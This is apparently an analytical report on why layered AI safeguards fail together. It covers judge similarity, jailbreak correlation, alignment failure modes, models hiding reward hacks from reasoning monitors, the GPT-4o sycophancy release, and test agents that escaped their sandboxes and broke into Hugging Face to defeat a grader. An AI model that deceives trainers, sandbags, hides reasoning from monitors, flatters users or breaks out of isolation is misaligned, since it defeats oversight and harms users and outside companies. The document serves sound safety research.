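Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group, adjusting for the agreement expected by chance. The trend was steeper among models trained further to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar data for that training, but the study did not test this by varying the data.

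They also compared a few models with different architectures and concluded that architecture may matter less than data. Their figures don't clearly support this. Among the instruction-trained models, a Falcon model with the usual transformer architecture had a similarity of about 0.17 to a comparable Llama model, while a Falcon model with the Mamba architecture had a similarity of only 0.07 to the same Llama model. This suggests that architecture matters, though they compared too few models to show how much.

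The trend depends on how expected agreement is defined. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned negative. However, they again estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so the analysis can miss the similarity within a set of very similar models. When it included only OpenAI's models, they hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

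A controlled experiment gives better evidence about training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with small models that another project had trained on 25 mixtures of data. Each mixture had three training runs, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The researchers made two versions of each model with the same safety training, for a total of 150, and measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts succeeded against each version.

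| What two models had in common | Correlation between the prompts that worked |
|---|---|
| Same training run | 0.98 |
| Same data, different run | 0.81 |
| Different data | 0.78 |

Sharing the data mixture added about 0.03 to the correlation, while sharing the run added about 0.17. The mixture had more effect on how often a model failed than on which prompts it failed on. Shared data therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason that models have the same weaknesses, since two runs on the same data were only slightly more alike than two runs on different data.

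This doesn't rule out shared training data as a cause. Models with different mixtures still had a correlation of 0.78, and they shared an architecture and safety training. Their mixtures may also have contained much of the same public text, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the mixture but not of sharing no data at all. The largest models had a billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models of 2026. The correlations were calculated from averages over many replies, which makes them higher than φ would be for single verdicts.

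The result is still useful for choosing judges. Ghanem points out that judges from different vendors usually share much of their training data. The experiment suggests checking first whether the vendors use the same underlying model, because two safeguards built on the same one may fail on nearly the same cases. Ghanem's broader claim, that shared origins make models fail together when they write, defend and test software, remains a hypothesis.

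### Verdicts on isolated actions

Yang's judges failed together more often than expected by chance, but the study wasn't designed to detect an interaction. Each layer assessed the actions without access to the other layers' verdicts, so a miss by Haiku couldn't make Opus more likely to miss the same action. No action changed the conditions for the next one. Extra harm and slower repair couldn't be measured either, because none of the dangerous actions ran.

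In practice, an agent takes many actions in sequence, and missing one bad action could make later ones harder to catch. For example, a judge might let an agent create a new administrator account, and later commands from that account might look routine to every judge. Replaying the sequence with the first action blocked, and again with it allowed, would test this. A judge could also weaken human review by sending reviewers so many actions that they stop reading carefully.

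The study also left out two ways the stack could do worse in practice. First, Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy, so a judge might be too lenient with an agent built on a similar model. Yang's study couldn't reveal this because it used prepared test cases, not actions from a working agent. Second, an attacker who knew the rules could write commands that match none of their patterns, leaving only the judges to stop those commands.

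## Alignment techniques that rest on the same conditions

Rules and judges deal with whatever an agent tries to do, but developers would prefer an agent that doesn't try anything dangerous. Alignment techniques are ways of training or building a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. No known technique is fully reliable, so developers combine several. Dung and Mai asked whether those techniques would fail under the same conditions.

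Dung and Mai first released their paper in October 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. They reasoned about which conditions could defeat each technique, based on earlier research and how the technique works. They did not run experiments or measure failure rates.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those people with another model, which rates answers against a written set of principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the capable model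 will outperform the supervisor.

In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside an already trained model that go with a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

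Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven that could affect many techniques:

- Cost: the technique makes a system so expensive, or so much less capable, that developers skip it.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models begin to feign the aims that their developers want.
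- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: what a model learns from alignment training turns dangerous in unfamiliar situations.

In the table, a cross marks a condition that could defeat the technique, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai found the case unclear.

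| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | ✗ | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| RLAIF | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | – | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | – | – | ✗ | – | – | – | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
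| Iterated amplification | ✗ | – | – | – | – | – | ✗ |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six definite failure modes. RLHF has five of them and avoids the sixth, collusion, only because no second AI takes part in the rating. Scientist AI overlaps least with the other techniques, since its one definite failure mode is cost, which it shares only with iterated amplification.

Cost is the only one of the seven items on the list that describes a layer nobody installs, since the other six describe a layer that is in place but doesn't work. Companies are least likely to pay for the techniques that differ most from ordinary training, so the stack that developers can most easily assemble today has the most overlap.

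Dung and Mai see an opportunity to combine debate with representation engineering, because bad generalisation is the only condition that makes both fail. It is uncertain whether anyone can combine them, because debate is based on the assumption that a model acquires its abilities and aims in the same process, and companies now teach most abilities first and adjust behaviour afterwards. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model that anyone had trained with debate.

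### What a cross is worth

A cross could stand for a 2% chance of failure or a 90% chance. Two crosses in a column mark a shared condition, which acts like a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's model. It makes joint failures more frequent than they would be if the techniques failed independently, but when the condition holds, one technique may still work while the other fails.

Conditions are much harder to study than inputs. A developer can run a program on a million inputs but can't train a million frontier models to see how often deception emerges. So nobody knows each technique's failure rate, which is needed to tell whether these techniques fail together more often than they would by chance.

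Dung and Mai deliberately chose general failure modes because those are the most dangerous for a stack. They left out weaknesses specific to one technique, such as the possibility that people in a debate find falsehoods as persuasive as truths. This is a sensible way to look for shared weaknesses, but it makes the number of shared crosses a poor estimate of how much the techniques overlap. The survey also covers only methods that shape the model itself. Dung and Mai consider monitoring, safety tests and governance promising additions to a stack because these methods work so differently.

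Some of the table's entries are debatable even on the paper's own reasoning. Dung and Mai's table doesn't mark deception or collusion as failure modes for iterated amplification, but they argue in the text that the AI systems working on different pieces of a task might do both. Adding those two crosses would give iterated amplification four failure modes, and it would stand out much less. They also treat extreme capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI in the text, while the table has a question mark there.

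### If the model deceives its trainers

Deception is the clearest example of a common cause here. A deceptive model behaves as its trainers want during training so that they won't remove its real aims.

RLHF doesn't correct a deceptive model's hidden aims, because the model gives the good answers that raters reward and its aims never affect the score. An AI evaluator would be judging the same answers. Under weak-to-strong generalisation, the model can produce whatever its weaker supervisor would approve, although Dung and Mai allow that sufficiently good feedback might prevent deceptive aims from forming. All three techniques judge behaviour during training, when a deceptive model behaves well.

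Researchers using representation engineering look inside the model, so a model can't defeat the technique just by behaving well. Dung and Mai still count it as vulnerable because, if deception emerges before researchers apply it, the model might be able to mislead them about its internal activity. That is much harder than giving acceptable answers, so their judgement is more speculative for representation engineering than for RLHF.

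Debate might still work if the models are deceptive, because training rewards each debater for exposing the other's lies. But developers could well use two copies of one model as the debaters, and copies of a deceptive model are obvious candidates for collusion, which defeats debate. Deception also overlaps with bad generalisation, since a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere has generalised dangerously, whatever its reasons. The columns of the table are therefore correlated too, and debate is less safe from deception than its row suggests.

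Scientist AI would have no aims to hide, provided that goals don't emerge on their own in a sufficiently capable system, but nobody has built a version capable enough to test this.

Deception could also undermine the evidence developers use to decide whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview using sources that include an alignment audit, early use by staff, monitoring of training data, experience with earlier models and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. Anthropic describes these sources as "often independent". That may be true for ordinary faults, but a model that behaved well whenever it might get caught could appear safe in the audit, the early use and the monitoring all at once.

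Anthropic accepts that good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence against a model of that kind, but argues that Mythos Preview isn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. If that is right, the tests of its ability to act covertly matter far more than the other tests, which depend on them. A model that deliberately did badly on the covert-ability tests would undermine the whole assessment.

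### Does the model know which safeguards it faces?

Even a hostile model arguably wouldn't defeat all its safeguards at once. It would have to know what they were, and it would struggle to probe for them without setting off an alarm. Safeguards that restrict what a model can do, for example by limiting its memory or computing power, also leave it less able to attack the rest, which would be a buffering interaction.

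This argument is about an adversary, so it doesn't help with most of Dung and Mai's failure modes, since only deception and collusion need anything like a plan. For example, people who can't tell whether a superhuman system's answer is true will give it bad feedback whether or not the system knows anything about them.

The argument is half right about deception. Uncertainty about the safeguards may well stop a deceptive model from acting on its aims, but it won't reveal them. The model doesn't have to identify each safeguard if it can satisfy them all by behaving well whenever somebody might be watching, and uncertainty makes that policy more attractive. But the model then has to keep behaving well for as long as it remains uncertain.

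The weakest part is the claim that a model can't learn about its safeguards without setting off an alarm. In training, setting off alarms is how it learns. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule pays when

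reward for violating − (chance of detection × penalty) > reward for complying

Suppose a violation earns 1, the penalty is 1, and compliance earns 0.4 on average because the task is hard to do honestly. If the monitor detects 90% of violations, a violation earns 0.1 on average, so compliance earns more. But if the monitor detects only 20% of some unusual kind of violation, that kind earns 0.8 on average, and training will reinforce it once the model has produced it by chance. This can happen even if the model has no information about the monitor. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe.

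In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a monitor that works well early in training may miss cheating later. The argument from ignorance therefore holds best for safeguards that never influence the reward. If developers keep a monitor out of training, the model isn't trained to evade it, but this protection ends if they start using the monitor in training.

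### A penalty on what the model wrote

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can read this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found in March 2025 that models planning to cheat on a task often stated the plan openly, sometimes writing "Let's hack". It also warned that models can learn to hide their intent and keep misbehaving if training puts strong pressure on their written reasoning.

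In October 2026, Google described a run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally also fell on the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

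| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related words | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model took silently | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating appears from the solutions to have risen by about a quarter, but anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

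If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number that the model acknowledged fell by only about 10%, much less than the 61% drop in vocabulary. For every 100 hacks at the start of training, there were 126 by the end. The model acknowledged about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the later 126, so unacknowledged hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Most of the drop in vocabulary must therefore have come from the model writing less, or in milder words, about hacks that it still acknowledged or had merely considered. A keyword monitor might have missed many of these, but a careful reader could still have found nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of training.

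Baum's arithmetic explains how one error could have this effect. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, which would often have reduced its reward, or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, which reduced its reward little or not at all. Training therefore preserved the behaviour and removed some of the evidence that a monitor needs.

Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less and less in the other run. It doesn't show that the pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model found more shortcuts. We also can't tell from two small runs how quickly a much larger model would learn to stop mentioning hacking.

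### Similar accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three such incidents. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out.) In about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward signal. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate fault had already exposed fewer than one in 10,000 samples of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of training. Before that, Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had no clear policy on whether to avoid this.

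Redwood, an AI safety research group, guesses that separate teams built the training tasks and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. An inspection of that size would miss an error affecting 8% of samples only about once in 4,000 tries. It would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the rarer error.

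The effect on the models is much harder to establish. A forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, summarises tests in which Anthropic asked models to continue work that already contained small acts of research sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. Such disagreement can mislead a monitor that reads only one of the two. But all three models had the same training error, so the error alone can't explain why Mythos Preview was so different.

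OpenAI discovered its own case after building a tool to scan past training runs. Some of the models that graded attempts during training had been able to read the reasoning behind those attempts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader handled 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grades, and a general score of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's independent assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees that the damage was probably small.

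The reviewer also describes a kind of damage that those tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader penalized it each time. That would be only 15 attempts in every million, but training is large enough that the model might still learn never to mention it. The general score would stay the same because nothing else about the reasoning had changed. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%. If it had, the monitor and the test of the monitor would have failed together, because both depended on the model writing such things down.

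### One text behind several safeguards

A model that leaves things out of its reasoning matters more when more safeguards rely on that reasoning. OpenAI monitors reasoning to detect cheating by its most advanced models and misconduct by its internal agents. A model that had learned to leave things out would weaken both kinds of monitoring at once. Redwood says that Anthropic relied much less on readable reasoning in its risk report, so the exposure did less damage to its case for safety. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight, so developers may lose this evidence even if they make no such mistakes.

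Google's error was a common cause of failure for any monitors that read the model's reasoning. They would all tend to miss the same silent hacks, and no monitor would have to fail first for the others to fail. The run looks like a linked disturbance between training and monitoring, because training failed to stop the hacks and left a model that mentioned fewer of them, which made a monitor more likely to fail too.

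The size of that link can be calculated from the same figures by considering a hypothetical monitor that catches exactly the hacks the model acknowledges. At the start of training, it misses 11.2% of hacks. A developer who expected that rate to hold would predict 14 misses among the 126 later hacks, but the monitor would miss 46. The two-layer formula doesn't account for this effect because it assumes fixed miss rates.

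Google's comparison run tested the source of the silence by removing the pressure that produced it. Hu and colleagues' method is closer to clearing the fallen timber at Routt. When a monitor detects a hack during training, the method confines what the model learns from that hack to a designated set of parameters, which the researchers later remove. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect.

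Google's figures don't cover recovery, so they can't establish a compound disturbance. But the legacy here is more durable than the altered prompts around Vicuna, which lasted for a single request, because the habit of not acknowledging hacks is in the model's weights. Correcting the penalty wouldn't automatically remove it. Redwood warns that later models could inherit the habit if developers train them on the affected model's reasoning. Google could measure recovery by continuing to train the affected model without the faulty penalty and recording how long it takes before the model acknowledges its hacks as often as it did at the start.

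## The GPT-4o update that passed its release checks

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not this was warranted. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update had passed several release checks, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

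OpenAI published two explanations of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, is short and mentions only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, describes the training and the checks in detail.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented it as an improvement in intelligence and personality but conceded that the model still "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began moving everyone back to an older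 version, which took about 24 hours.

### Four checks

Much of what is known about the decision to release the update comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and then tried those on some users. The winning version was known internally as HH.

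| Check | What it measured | Result for HH | How OpenAI weighed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good | In favour of release |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best candidates | Could block a release |
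| Expert testers | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time talking to it | Slightly "off" | Overruled |
| Trial with users | Thumbs up or down, choices between two replies, and how people used ChatGPT | Users preferred it and came back more often | Decisive |

None of the launch tests targeted sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of the release process. It measured deception and factual errors, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so the omission wasn't due to a technical obstacle.

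### User approval as a reward and as evidence

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the April update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings in the trial to choose HH from the candidates, and cited users' approval when it decided to release the update. A model that had learned to please people would do well at every stage, so the trial was more likely to favor a model with this fault than to expose the fault.

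People do seem to reward flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises experiments with 2,405 people that a Stanford group published in *Science*. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more and wanted to use it again. This casts doubt on one of OpenAI's first remedies, giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction, because if flattered people keep coming back, a longer trial may have the same bias as a short one. However, many users complained about HH within two days, so the trial's averages must have hidden a good deal of irritation.

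One release can't show whether the checks fail together more often than chance would predict, and the answer also depends on which faults are counted. Suppose three checks each catch 90% of ordinary faults but only 5% of sycophancy faults, and one fault in twenty is sycophancy. Each check then misses about 14% of all faults. If their misses were independent, all three would miss 0.3% of faults. Instead, all three miss 4.4%, about fifteen times as many, and nearly all of those are sycophancy faults.

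For sycophancy alone, though, the same three checks fail independently. Each misses 95% of such faults, so all three miss 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 86%. It is unsurprising that several tests miss a fault none of them was designed to find. Their failures are correlated only when sycophancy is pooled with other faults, much as when Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs are mixed with easy ones.

### The warning that OpenAI overruled

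The expert testers did notice a problem, but accounts differ on how specific their warning was. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too prone to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise, and opened a channel on the company's chat system to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. The difference matters because it is easier to excuse a company for discounting a vague unease than for discounting a named fault. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' concerns, a decision it now calls wrong.

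So the testers didn't share the blind spot of the other checks. If any one check could have blocked the release, their warning would have stopped it. OpenAI instead weighed the results against one another, and a good result from the user trial outweighed the testers' objection. Without that trial, OpenAI might well have held HH back. A misleading check can therefore leave a company worse off than relying on its best check alone, which correlated failure cannot do by itself.

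This is the best evidence in the episode that one safeguard's failure affected another. It depends on OpenAI's recollection of its reasons, and nobody can test what OpenAI would have decided without the trial.

### Did the training changes make one another worse?

The checks all examined a finished model, which OpenAI had made by combining several changes. OpenAI usually tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

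Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering reply, and two new signals each add 0.6. With only one new signal, flattery still loses 0.4 points, so training discourages it. With both, flattery gains 0.2 points, so training encourages it. This would be an amplifying interaction because the model's behaviour changes abruptly when the total reward passes zero, even though the rewards themselves only add up.

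OpenAI's account doesn't establish that this is what happened. The changes looked beneficial on tests that did not measure sycophancy, so one of them could have made the model sycophantic on its own. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found a single cause, too much weight on the conversations that users had liked. Each change could also have added a little sycophancy until the total became obvious, without any interaction between them. The rollback couldn't distinguish these explanations because it removed every change at once.

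To find out, OpenAI would have to train four models from the same starting point and measure how often each one agrees with users when it shouldn't. The table gives two sets of invented results for a change to user feedback and a change to memory.

| | If the changes interact | If feedback alone is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 10% | 10% |
| User feedback only | 14% | 28% |
| Memory only | 12% | 12% |
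| Both changes | 30% | 30% |
| Interaction (I), in percentage points | 30 − 14 − 12 + 10 = 14 | 30 − 28 − 12 + 10 = 0 |

The combined model is equally sycophantic in both columns, so measuring only that model would not distinguish between them. Training runs differ by chance, so each of the four models would need several runs. The grader should be one that played no part in training. A fifth model could have both changes but a stronger main reward signal. If its sycophancy fell back to around 10%, that would support OpenAI's explanation of the mechanism.

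Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes would need 1,024 models. An alternative that needs only eleven is to train one model with all ten changes and ten more that each leave out one. This would identify any change whose removal makes the fault disappear, but it could miss the cause if two different changes can each produce the fault.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured some of the suspected influences separately. In three collections of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate. This weakens the idea that human feedback always teaches flattery, although none of the collections consisted of ChatGPT's own ratings.

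Memory seems a more plausible cause. Putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average across 14 models, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues combined two kinds of personal information rather than changes to training. The user's profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points, and a long conversation typical of the user, without the profile, raised it by 1.7. Together they raised it by 3.5. Measured from the same baseline, the interaction is 3.5 − 7.0 − 1.7, or about −5.2 points, which is strongly buffering.

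Some of that is because the conversation separated the profile from the question. An unrelated conversation about science and mathematics also cut the profile's effect from 7.0 points to 3.9. Even so, two influences that each make a model more agreeable can have a smaller effect together than one of them has alone. OpenAI's suggestion that its changes combined badly is plausible, but it needs separate evidence.

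### Do the new checks work?

OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These improvements are large, and the measurements show that OpenAI could now detect the fault it had missed.

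But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If similar graders supplied both the reward in training and the scores in testing, any kind of flattery they failed to recognise would get through both, just as user approval had counted twice in April. The trials with real users reduce this risk because the conversations were new, but they don't remove it if the same graders scored those conversations.

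OpenAI soon used its new check on the sort of small personality change that had gone wrong before. Later that August, it made GPT-5 warmer because users found it too formal. In a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no figures.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported results for mental health and emotional reliance but no separate sycophancy score, though OpenAI may have tested for sycophancy without publishing the result. The same document describes a decision similar to the one about HH. The new default model for paying users, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, and OpenAI released it after a trial with users showed no increase in undesirable responses. That trial measured bad responses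 instead of approval, which is a much better reason for discounting a warning, although a trial can still miss rare harms.

Outside studies suggest that sycophancy is still common. A user profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2. In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly gave up established climate facts when users objected.

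Neither study tests whether OpenAI's release process would stop another HH. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler drew on earlier work at OpenAI to ask what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them. OpenAI could test its release process by running HH and the versions before it through its current checks and publishing the scores.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI quickly replaced HH with an earlier version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify as GG, from late March. GG was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The company also adjusted GG's system prompt, though by its own account this has less effect than further training.

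GPT-5 was supposed to replace GPT-4o in August 2025, but users attached to the older model objected, and OpenAI brought it back within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, so people could use some version of it for more than nine months after the rollback. GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was withdrawn, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

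The users' attachment was a legacy in the ecologists' sense, because it made the model harder to remove. But it had built up over many months of using GPT-4o, and HH was available for only a few days. The evidence of harm can't show what effect HH had either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. But other sycophantic versions were in use for most of that period.

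The episode doesn't look like a compound disturbance. Going back to the earlier version undid all of the update's training changes at once, so the repair would probably have taken about a day no matter how many changes there were. The slower recovery was from a fault that the earlier version already had.

HH could also have had a less visible effect. If OpenAI trained later models on the ratings that users gave HH, users' approval of its flattery could have influenced those models. OpenAI could check by training two otherwise identical models, one with the ratings from those days and one without, and comparing how often each flatters people.

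## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update in about a day because the update left little behind, unlike the break-in of July 2026. In that break-in, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They left messages, accounts and stolen keys on several companies' machines, and other agents used some of these days later.

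OpenAI published a technical report in August, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the agents behaved. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read in that time, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, for most of the reading. They warn that they couldn't rule out being misled by it.

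### The safeguards and the server they shared

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and relied on other safeguards. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and should have had no contact with other agents or access to the internet. Security software watched for suspicious activity, and staff could stop a test. The agents should also have been unable to reach the code that graded them.

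Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a package server called Artifactory. Many agents shared the server, and it could reach the internet. The isolation between agents and the limits on their network access therefore both depended on this one server, which made it a possible common cause of failure.

| Date | What happened | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file | Isolation |
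| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the server | Network limits |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator rights on the server and created accounts | Access controls |
| June 27 | Security software raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | Human response |
| July 4–7 | Agents' traffic crashed the server; staff found the break-in, rebuilt the server and restarted testing | – |
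| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Network limits, isolation |
| July 10 | An agent found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and shared them | – |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers until Hugging Face shut them out | Hugging Face's defences, OpenAI's monitoring |
| July 13 | Agents stole the key that the package server used to approve administrators | Access controls |
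| July 19 | Agents in a later test found the stolen key and regained administrator rights; security software raised an alert | Access controls, protection of grading code |

About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On July 19, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and it said so publicly the next day.

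The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. The damage to customers was small. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models.

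### A check that didn't exist

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had come to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most of them focused more on how the test graded answers. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

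Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right flag for any task, so they hardly needed the answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a second check would examine their transcripts to see whether they had found the flag in the intended way. Much of their later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past that check.

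OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks. The agents broke into another company partly to defeat a safeguard that they wrongly believed was in place because of a paper they had read.

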